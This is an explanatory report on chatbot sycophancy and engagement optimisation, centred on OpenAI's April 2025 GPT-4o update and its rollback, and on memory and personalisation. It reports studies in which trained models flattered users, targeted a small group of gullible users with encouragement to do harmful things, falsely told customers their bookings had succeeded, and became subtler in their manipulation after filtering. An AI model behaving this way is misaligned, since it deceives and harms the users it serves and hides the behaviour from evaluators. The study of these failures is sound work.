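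Sycophancy can also come from the written instructions that many companies now give AI judges for grading answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model, one of Meta's open models, with instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a version whose instructions played those values down. The team had picked values likely to cause trouble, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

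Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy appears before a company trains a model on preferences. They tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models had at least 92 percent of their later score before the preference stage, when they had learned only from ordinary text and examples of good answers. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

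This is good evidence that removing user feedback would not remove sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also conclude that if sycophancy comes mainly from example answers, the developers who chose those examples have less reason to blame their users. But we can infer little about LUPO from this result, because the three models were research projects and had not gone through repeated rounds of training on the clicks of hundreds of millions of people. A final stage can also have a large effect in some cases. On a test of whether models echo users' opinions, one of the three rose from about 80 percent before the preference stage to 93.5 percent in its finished version, though most of that increase came after the preference stage.

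### Learning whom to flatter

An average preference can hide a small group of users who reward harmful answers. Suppose 98 of 100 people give a thumbs up to honest advice about drinking, and the other two give one only if the chatbot encourages them to drink. A model that is always honest gets 98 thumbs up. If it can tell the two groups apart and encourages only those two people to drink, it gets 100, so training on approval rewards it for treating the groups differently.

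Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would find this strategy. They took a safety-trained Llama model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that did not work.

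Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging people's harmful wishes and falsely telling customers that their bookings had succeeded. When the researchers made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions. It encouraged only those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Standard tests often rated the manipulative models as no more sycophantic than before, because the tests did not involve the kind of person the models had learned to target. Adding safety examples to the training had little effect on the behavior but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another AI filter out harmful conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

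In the experiment, the researchers wrote clues to gullibility into the descriptions of susceptible users and programmed those users to reward bad advice. The results therefore show what training can do if such users exist and their messages reveal their gullibility, but not how common such users are on ChatGPT.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their judgment about values or lead them to act against those values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, each kind of severe risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs up more often than average.

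People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and some may sincerely want a chatbot to decide things for them. Anthropic's results still suggest the problem is more than theoretical, especially since the researchers also tested a preference model designed to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and found that it did not reliably steer answers away from these risks.

### Approval, time and return diverge

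A company can also train a chatbot on how people use it. The company might reward answers that keep people talking or bring them back the next day. In experiments with real users, chatbots trained for these goals have turned out different from chatbots trained on approval.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta AI that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted heart reactions. They then compared the versions in an A/B test in which each answered at least a million prompts.

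| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training on users' heart reactions made the chatbot more cheerful and less helpful. It also made it say goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In one case, the version that put the most weight on hearts said goodbye in reply after reply while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A company that wanted people to spend as long as possible with its chatbot would want fewer goodbyes and more follow-up questions.

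The 28 percent rise in hearts was small in absolute terms, roughly three more per 10,000 messages, and it came with a 16 percent drop in the helpfulness score. The largest increases were in role-playing, relationship advice and companionship.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the companion app Chai openly tried to make its chatbot more engaging. The researchers left the chatbot unchanged. For each message, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, and a reward model picked one to show. The researchers compared three reward models on new users over 30 days. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether they would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether they would do both.

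| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Picking replies that people accepted barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention about twice as much as picking replies that kept people talking. Chai's users came for entertainment, and the paper has placeholders where some figures should be, so the exact numbers may not apply to ChatGPT. But the difference supports Nick Turley's claim that people return to a product that does what they want, even if they don't spend longer with it.

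Meta's character chatbots are the clearest recent case of training for engagement. Nie and colleagues state that they aimed to increase engagement, which they measured by breadth (roughly how regularly people used the chatbots) and depth (how much they used them). Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on users for a week each, and seven increased both measures. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

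Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict users' behavior, including whether someone would reply within ten minutes or click a thumbs up. It used these two predictions to help choose example answers for training but decided that such signals were too easy to exploit as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. People often clicked a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, alongside thanks and compliments, so the predictions favored flattery. The predictions also favored long answers over useful clarifying questions.

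Training a model to give engaging answers can reduce engagement. One version of Meta's model scored higher than the previous version on the reward model in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high share, but depth of use fell by 2.9 percent. The new version had learned to give answers that the reward model wrongly scored as engaging. Meta then began treating very high scores from the reward model as a warning sign.

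### What OpenAI has trained on

Public accounts show that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT on users' approval. OpenAI says it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward, and the Journal reports that it trained the model on users' choices between answers. Neither account, nor the published passages of Altman's "code red" memo, describes a reward for the time users spend or for their coming back.

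That doesn't prove OpenAI has never rewarded use directly. Its list of things it considers when choosing reward signals ends with "and so on", and OpenAI published it in May 2025, before the growth goals of that autumn.

Training on approval can also increase use without anyone planning it. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more of Meta AI's messages a heart on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. When the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of being active that week were 8 percent higher. If half of new users were normally still active by then, those odds would mean about 52 percent were. The finding does not show that the hearts, or the answers that earned them, caused people to stay, because someone who already likes a chatbot will probably both give more hearts and keep using it.

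Even a company that wants users to return has practical reasons to train on clicks. A click applies to a particular answer and arrives within seconds. Whether a user comes back next week may depend on dozens of answers, or on something that happened at work, so it is hard to use it to score any one answer. Han and colleagues note that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model.

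Whether users return is easier to measure in an A/B test of finished versions. Chai's experiment shows that selection can have a large effect even when the underlying chatbot never changes, though Chai selected individual replies, not whole models. OpenAI says it considers usage at this later stage, when it runs small A/B tests before releasing a new model and looks at "usage patterns" alongside thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences.

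## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on the strength of an A/B test, despite doubts among its own staff, and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI and its employees have since described the decision in unusual detail, so it is some of the best public evidence of how much weight the company gives to users' reactions and return visits.

### How version HH won

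By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. OpenAI says its staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model. The April changes involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, including the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Engineers trained many candidate versions in slightly different ways. They kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then gave those to some users in an A/B test. One version, which employees called HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither they nor OpenAI said how large the effect was.

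HH then went through a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, ran the check, and one member said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

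OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says some testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off but worried more about its tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review, but they leave different impressions of how much the people who approved the launch knew.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the company's tests before release measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users seeking dangerous help. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

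Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. With more time, OpenAI might have taken its testers' doubts more seriously, but it still would not have had a sycophancy score, because it had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI launched HH, it later wrote, because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model."

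### Rollout and rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing HH to all users |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and Sam Altman announces it |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, a process of about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
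| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer explanation |

Altman wrote on X that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained that it was calling them geniuses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user jokingly pitched a cafe for soggy cereal and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

In one of the more worrying exchanges, a user reportedly told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law, ChatGPT answered, "I’m proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

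The people in the A/B test may have liked HH partly because each of them saw only their own conversations. Someone whose business plan gets warm praise cannot easily tell that the chatbot praises every plan. Once everyone had HH, people could compare answers and test it with absurd ideas.

OpenAI's quickest remedy was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It could do this within hours, but such instructions affect answers less than training does. The full rollback replaced HH with a late-March version that employees called GG.

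GG, the version OpenAI restored for hundreds of millions of users, was sycophantic too. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying," and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding.

### OpenAI's two explanations

In its post of 29 April, OpenAI blamed the problem on training that put too much weight on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It did not mention the staff who had objected.

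OpenAI was more self-critical in its post of 2 May, disclosing the testers' doubts and calling the launch "the wrong call." It also broadened its technical explanation to the combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone.

People at OpenAI have emphasized different causes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined HH traced its sycophancy to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI could separate these causes by retraining the model with one change removed at a time and measuring each version's sycophancy. It has published no such comparison, and it described its account as an early assessment.

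OpenAI does not say in either post whether HH made users more likely to return daily. It says only that test users seemed to like the model, though it says its A/B tests normally cover usage patterns. The evidence that HH brought people back more often therefore comes from four unnamed employees.

### Did return visits overrule judgment?

Critics can reasonably say that OpenAI put a usage measure ahead of human judgment in this launch. Nick Turley's team had come to rely on return rates, and HH did well on daily return. OpenAI released HH over the objections of the people it employed to judge ChatGPT's tone. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

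Model Behavior's objection to HH strengthens the critics' case, because a chatbot that is too eager to keep a conversation going may well bring people back more often. If HH did, the A/B test counted in its favor a habit that the staff considered a defect.

But OpenAI may have trusted an imperfect measure of usefulness. HH had scored well on the company's own tests, and users both preferred its responses and returned to it more often, so OpenAI might have chosen it even if nobody had looked at return rates. OpenAI also decided to withdraw HH only three days after the release began, giving up any gain in daily use, and then publicly admitted its mistake.

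The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, probably a small share of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. Test users had liked the new version, HH. A company that cared only about its usage figures might have kept it and waited for the complaints to stop.

Public ridicule also hurts a company, though, so the reversal doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated flattery that people quietly enjoyed. OpenAI's handling of GG reflects worse on the company. It left GG in place for about a month before HH, then restored it despite knowing that it was sycophantic. The reported reason was GG's technical ability, not its effect on usage, but OpenAI still put that ability ahead of removing the flattery.

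The launch shows that OpenAI gave measured user reactions more weight than staff judgment in April 2025, but not that return visits decided the choice. Establishing that would require comparing HH's results with those of the rejected candidates. If another version had matched HH on user preference and on OpenAI's own tests but brought fewer people back, the choice of HH would suggest that the return rate was decisive.

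### Promises and what came of them

In the two posts OpenAI promised a long list of changes. Some are easier to check than others.

| Promise | Public evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 but gave sycophancy no section in its GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.6 safety reports |
| Let behavior problems block a release | OpenAI has added tests but has released models that did worse on some of them |
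| Give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try models early | Hard to check from outside |
| Improve offline tests and A/B tests | OpenAI now replays real conversations before release and counts some kinds of bad answers in A/B tests |
| Measure how well models follow the Model Spec | OpenAI published a set of tests in March 2026 |
| Announce even small updates and explain their limitations | The August 2026 update came with its own safety report, which included its weaknesses |
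| Offer a choice of personalities | Users can choose a style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm |

The test set in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) covers the whole Model Spec, so a model can remain sycophantic even if its overall compliance rises.

OpenAI has improved its offline tests, which it runs before any user sees a model. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write another. Software then looked for bad behavior in the new answers. The team studied about 1.3 million conversations and compared its predicted rates for 20 kinds of bad behavior with the actual rates after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so the team might have predicted 15 cases per 100,000 messages for a problem that occurred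 10 times.

This method could probably have caught HH, because its flattery was common and the researchers can detect problems as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. But someone has to decide to look for flattery and tell the software how to recognize it. The method also replaces only one answer at a time, in conversations that an earlier model helped to shape, so it would be worse at showing how a new model might lead someone astray over many messages.

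### Do bad results now stop a release?

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." If it had followed that rule a week earlier, it would have had grounds to hold HH back.

OpenAI's later record is mixed. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both models did slightly worse than their predecessors on OpenAI's offline test of emotional reliance, but the company still released them. In early A/B tests, the Thinking model did better than its predecessor, with high statistical confidence. The Instant model appeared to do worse than its predecessor, with low confidence, but it still did better than the version from August 2025.

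OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report of 6 August, describes a closer parallel. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the updated model for Plus and Pro subscribers, with simulated users who tried to draw out bad answers about self-harm. The model broke OpenAI's policy in 9.9 percent of its messages, compared with 3.3 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in its tests with real users, so it went ahead with the release and promised to investigate the difference.

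OpenAI therefore released a model that had done well in user tests despite a warning from another test, as it had with HH. But the August user tests counted harmful answers, whereas HH's tests had measured how much people liked the model and used it. The offline test was also deliberately extreme, and Sol still did better on it than the version OpenAI had been using in May. However, the user tests gave only weak reassurance, because harmful answers are so rare that small A/B tests measure them imprecisely, as OpenAI had said in its GPT-5.1 report.

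OpenAI does block some work until models pass safety tests. Because of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra-class models must pass before wider internal use, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

### The sycophancy scores

OpenAI's most direct evidence of improvement is in its *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025. The company scored answers to a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could provoke flattery. OpenAI doesn't define the scale, but lower scores are better.

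| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, thinking model | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were also less common with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. OpenAI had begun to use A/B tests to measure sycophancy, which it had missed with HH.

Restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o and adjusting its instructions ended the emergency, but these figures show that the problem remained. More than three months after HH, the latest GPT-4o still scored almost three times as high as its replacement on OpenAI's own test.

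OpenAI reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 by using a sycophancy score as a reward signal. A model trained this way may become more honest, or it may learn forms of flattery that the score doesn't detect. *GPT-5s are alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that making sycophancy subtler was a large short-term improvement but warns that it could become more dangerous once people stop noticing it. Similarly, in Williams and colleagues' experiment, filtering out harmful conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

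OpenAI also continued to use user preferences in training. GPT-5 came with a router, software that decides which model answers each question, and OpenAI trained the router partly on which responses people preferred.

OpenAI has not consistently published sycophancy scores. GPT-5.1's short report has none, and neither the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) nor the August report on GPT-5.6 lists a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but without published results, outsiders can't tell whether later models kept GPT-5's gains when OpenAI made them warmer.

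### From GPT-5's cooler manner to GPT-4o's retirement

After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers and made GPT-5.1 more conversational. *GPT 5.1 follows custom instructions and glazes* (slang for "flatters"), a review on the forum LessWrong, noted that GPT-5.1 was a step back on mental health and emotional reliance. It added that OpenAI's safety changes to GPT-5 between August and October had been much larger than the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

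GPT-4o's last users objected to GPT-5.2's safeguards as well as its tone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports complaints that GPT-5.2 was less in tune with them, partly because OpenAI had trained it to discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you," but only GPT-4o "made me feel it." Some tried to build a copy of GPT-4o on their own computers, using the original to train it.

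Applying OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent to an estimated 100 million daily users, Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that about 100,000 people were still using GPT-4o each day. The real number was probably higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's daily users in the hundreds of millions as early as spring 2025.

OpenAI disappointed some of its most attached customers when it retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. This is evidence that it won't keep every product people are hooked on. But OpenAI probably lost little revenue, because these customers were a small group and it could offer them newer models with adjustable warmth.

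### What independent tests have found

Outside researchers have mostly tested behavior related to sycophancy, such as how a model responds to someone in distress. In October 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but couldn't recognize harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises significantly better. GPT-5 still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

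OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's public models that summer, including for sycophancy. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned, and OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved most robustly. GPT-4o was among the models more willing to cooperate with misuse. The exercise let a competitor check OpenAI's work, but OpenAI has since replaced those models in ChatGPT.

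Evidence on more recent versions is mostly informal. In September 2026, Becca Caddy's TechRadar article *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that people found ChatGPT less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, while Reddit users disagreed about whether AI had become less sycophantic. Caddy asked whether the flattery had just become harder to spot.

A simple experiment could answer that question where impressions can't. A tester could give ChatGPT the same business plan many times, presenting it as the user's own in half the trials and as a stranger's in the rest. If ChatGPT judged the plan more favorably as the user's own, the difference would reveal flattery even in answers that sounded measured. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy tests, so outsiders could measure each new model without waiting for OpenAI to publish a score.

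## Memory and personalization

When ChatGPT answers regular users, it can draw on memory, which includes stored facts about them and material from past conversations. Memory could increase use by making answers more helpful, or by making it harder to switch to a rival that starts without the history. It could also lead the model to repeat users' own views back to them. A tester who tries out a business plan from a new account could miss this source of flattery.

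### How memory works

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design for chatbot memory, which doesn't require retraining the model. Software stores a fact about the user as text and adds it to the instructions the model reads before a conversation. If a user once said they were vegetarian, the model receives a note of that along with their request for dinner ideas.

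OpenAI introduced saved memories, a list of separate facts, in April 2024. A year later it added "dreaming", a background process that picks out useful context from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the version released on 4 June 2026, which combines many conversations into a summary and keeps it up to date. After a user's trip to Singapore, for example, the summary should list the trip as past instead of upcoming.

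ChatGPT can also draw on a user's written instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context is likely to help.

The new system went first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, and OpenAI said Free and Go users would get it within weeks. Before that, Free users had what OpenAI called a "lightweight" ability to refer to past chats, as BGR reported in June 2025. OpenAI said it could offer them the full system because it had cut the computing required to about a fifth. It still pays to run the system for people who pay nothing, so it presumably expects memory to help keep them, turn some into subscribers or improve the ads it shows them.

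Users can read and correct the summary, return to the older list of saved facts or turn memory off. They can also start a temporary chat that neither uses nor creates memories. Some answers include a list of the personal sources ChatGPT drew on, but OpenAI warns that both the summary and this list may be incomplete. Choosing "Don't mention this again" does not delete the original information. To remove a fact completely, users must delete it everywhere it appears, including the chat where they first mentioned it.

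Few people seem to have chosen what ChatGPT remembered under the older system. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep. But *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that more than 95 percent of memory updates did not follow a request to remember something.

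Dash found that 84 percent of the memories had a direct basis in what users had said, though 52 percent also contained psychological insights about the users. ChatGPT could therefore have had a fairly accurate profile of someone who had never asked it to remember anything. The June 2026 system is designed to rely even less on such requests.

### Choosing a personality

Personality settings control ChatGPT's conversational style separately from its memory. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a few optional personalities, and in November it expanded the choice to include Friendly, Professional, Candid, Quirky and Efficient. It later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users can also write their own instructions, such as a request for blunt criticism.

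These settings let OpenAI please people who want different things, which it failed to do when it replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5. The settings could increase use by giving each person a chatbot they enjoy talking to. They could also reduce flattery if people who are tired of praise choose Candid. But users can override the Model Spec's default against sycophancy, so someone who wants more flattery may be able to get it.

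### Does memory make answers more useful?

OpenAI argues that memory lets ChatGPT give more accurate answers and saves people from repeating themselves. In one of its examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy to make their flash work automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the photographer to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it recommends a part that fits their camera and housing. An answer like this could shorten the conversation and still give the person a reason to come back.

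The new system also recalls facts more reliably, scoring 82.8 percent on OpenAI's internal tests of factual recall, up from 67.9 percent for the 2025 system, according to *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory System with “Dreaming” Architecture to Cut Stale Context* (2026). OpenAI also tests whether ChatGPT follows users' preferences and keeps up with changes over time, but it describes no test of whether ChatGPT leaves out accurate memories that don't belong in the answer.

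People don't always prefer answers that use facts about them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer in each pair with access to facts about the person and the other without. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use those facts.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
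|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only when they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The results also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred GPT-5.2's answers with memory by 44.1 to 34.9 percent, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it by 59.5 to 30.7 percent. The researchers chose pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the figures don't apply to everyday questions, where memory may change little.

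AI judges chose the answers with memory substantially more often than the participants did. A company that relied on such judges could therefore personalize its chatbot more than its users wanted.

Two longer trials found little sign that memory makes a chatbot more appealing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks, and randomly chose whether the AI could access each person's earlier chats. Access had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI.

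*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships. The chatbot remembered previous sessions for one group, had information from a survey for another, and had neither for a third. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated conversations than on personalization, though personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

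In both trials the researchers assigned the topics and set the schedule. Memory probably helps more with someone's own long project, such as planning a house move, than with an assigned conversation. Because participants returned on a schedule, the trials also can't show whether memory makes people more likely to come back by choice. OpenAI could test this by turning memory off for a random group of new users and comparing how many of them and of other new users still used ChatGPT months later, but it has published no such result.

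### The cost of starting again with a rival

Memory can make ChatGPT harder to leave, even if it doesn't make it more enjoyable. Suppose a rival chatbot would save someone five minutes a week, but they would first need two hours to explain their work, health and family to it. They would need 24 weeks to recover that time. If they could transfer the information in ten minutes, they would need two weeks.

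Someone may keep using ChatGPT because they don't want to start again with a competitor, even one they think is better. This weakens OpenAI's argument that people return because ChatGPT helps them. Switching also tends to get harder the more someone uses ChatGPT, so OpenAI has a reason to want people to bring more parts of their lives to it.

Users can already take their ChatGPT history with them by using OpenAI's export tool. Zaman and Hoque used it to collect more than 200,000 conversations from 1,252 people, so ordinary users can manage the export. But another chatbot still has to turn years of chats into something it can use.

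A simpler method is to ask ChatGPT for a summary. Participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study used a prompt in their own accounts to generate a profile of themselves and their preferences on about ten topics. A person can paste a profile like this into a rival chatbot. Since October 2025, Anthropic has let users import one into Claude's memory.

Importing a profile probably removes much of the difficulty of switching chatbots for someone who mainly wants a chatbot to know their job, diet and writing style. It helps less for someone with hundreds of conversations about one project, because a short profile leaves out most of the detail. OpenAI's move from a list of facts to a summary may also make switching harder, because a user could copy the old list in full, but the summary may omit things that ChatGPT can still look up in past chats.

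Memory hasn't stopped people from leaving ChatGPT so far. Among people in YipitData's panel who had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, far more dropped ChatGPT than Claude. But they had had time to build up a history with both, so switching was easier for them than for someone who had used only ChatGPT. None of the published retention figures separate the effect of memory from the effects of price, habit or model quality.

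### Does memory make the model agree more?

After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI said it had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it "broadly increases it." Outside researchers have since tested this, mostly by giving models facts about a user and checking whether the models' answers change.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, which the researchers condensed into memory profiles. The researchers then gave five models ten stories based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged all the original posters to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

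| Model | Sycophantic answers without memory | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

The profiles affected the first three models much more than the full conversations did. For Claude Sonnet 4, the conversations added only 2 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than the facts in it. If so, OpenAI could reduce sycophancy by changing the model's instructions for using memory, without deleting any stored information.

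When Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini had accurately inferred a student's political views from the conversations, its explanations of policy also matched those views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Pulipaka and colleagues found much higher rates in a test designed to provoke failures. They gave 18 models objective questions along with memories that included the user's beliefs or claims of expertise. A model failed if it deferred to those memories in at least one of three attempts. The median failure rate was 97 percent. GPT-4o failed in 88 percent of cases, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59 percent. Failures fell substantially when the researchers turned the memories off, which shows that memory can cause sycophancy. But the test doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose cases that other models had failed.

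A memory can also make a model get facts wrong. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) preceded a factual question with a user's mistaken recollection, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Among three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell the most, from 56.1 to 40.2 percent.

Personalization doesn't always make models more compliant. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented user profiles and had an AI judge compare their answers with ones written without a profile. When people asked for personal advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating in 66 percent of comparisons, but more accepting of the person's view of their problem in only 27 percent. In debates, the personalized answer was more open to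 the user's position in about 70 percent of comparisons.

Kelley and Riedl also used stories from the Reddit forum and found that profiles made no consistent difference to how models assigned blame. Jain and colleagues gave models real users' profiles and told them to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl did not tell models how to use the profiles. The instruction to personalize may explain why the results conflict.

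None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's own memory system. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 suggest that OpenAI's later models are less prone to the effect than many others, and OpenAI's cautious statement of May 2025 remains plausible. The experiments also didn't measure whether people return more often to a model that mirrors them, so they don't establish a link between mirroring and engagement.

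Reducing memory-related sycophancy can make memory less useful. Pulipaka and colleagues let models see only memories that closely matched the question. The strictest setting cut the sycophancy failure rate from 88 to 14 percent, but it raised the share of cases in which models missed some or all of the helpful memories from 20 to 97 percent.

Sam Altman asked for more personalization in his "code red" memo of December 2025. Personalization worries clinicians because chatbots can reinforce delusions in people vulnerable to psychosis. Jain and colleagues cite a man who became convinced, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. Without memory, someone in his position can start a new chat and get an answer that does not draw on the earlier exchanges. With memory, the belief can carry over, and the model may treat it as an established fact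 about the user's work.

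## Features that start or lengthen conversations

Memory also lets OpenAI bring people back with content they haven't asked for. ChatGPT can prepare a briefing on a subject someone discussed last week, or text them when there is news. Other features work within a conversation, such as ending an answer with an offer that invites another message.

### Features that start a visit

OpenAI launched Pulse, a daily briefing, for Pro subscribers on 25 September 2025. ChatGPT researched topics overnight, choosing them based on the subscriber's past chats, memories, reactions to earlier briefings and, with permission, Gmail and calendar. In the morning the subscriber saw illustrated cards and could ask questions about each. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* gives the example of a gardener who loves tomatoes and receives research on the best variety for their space.

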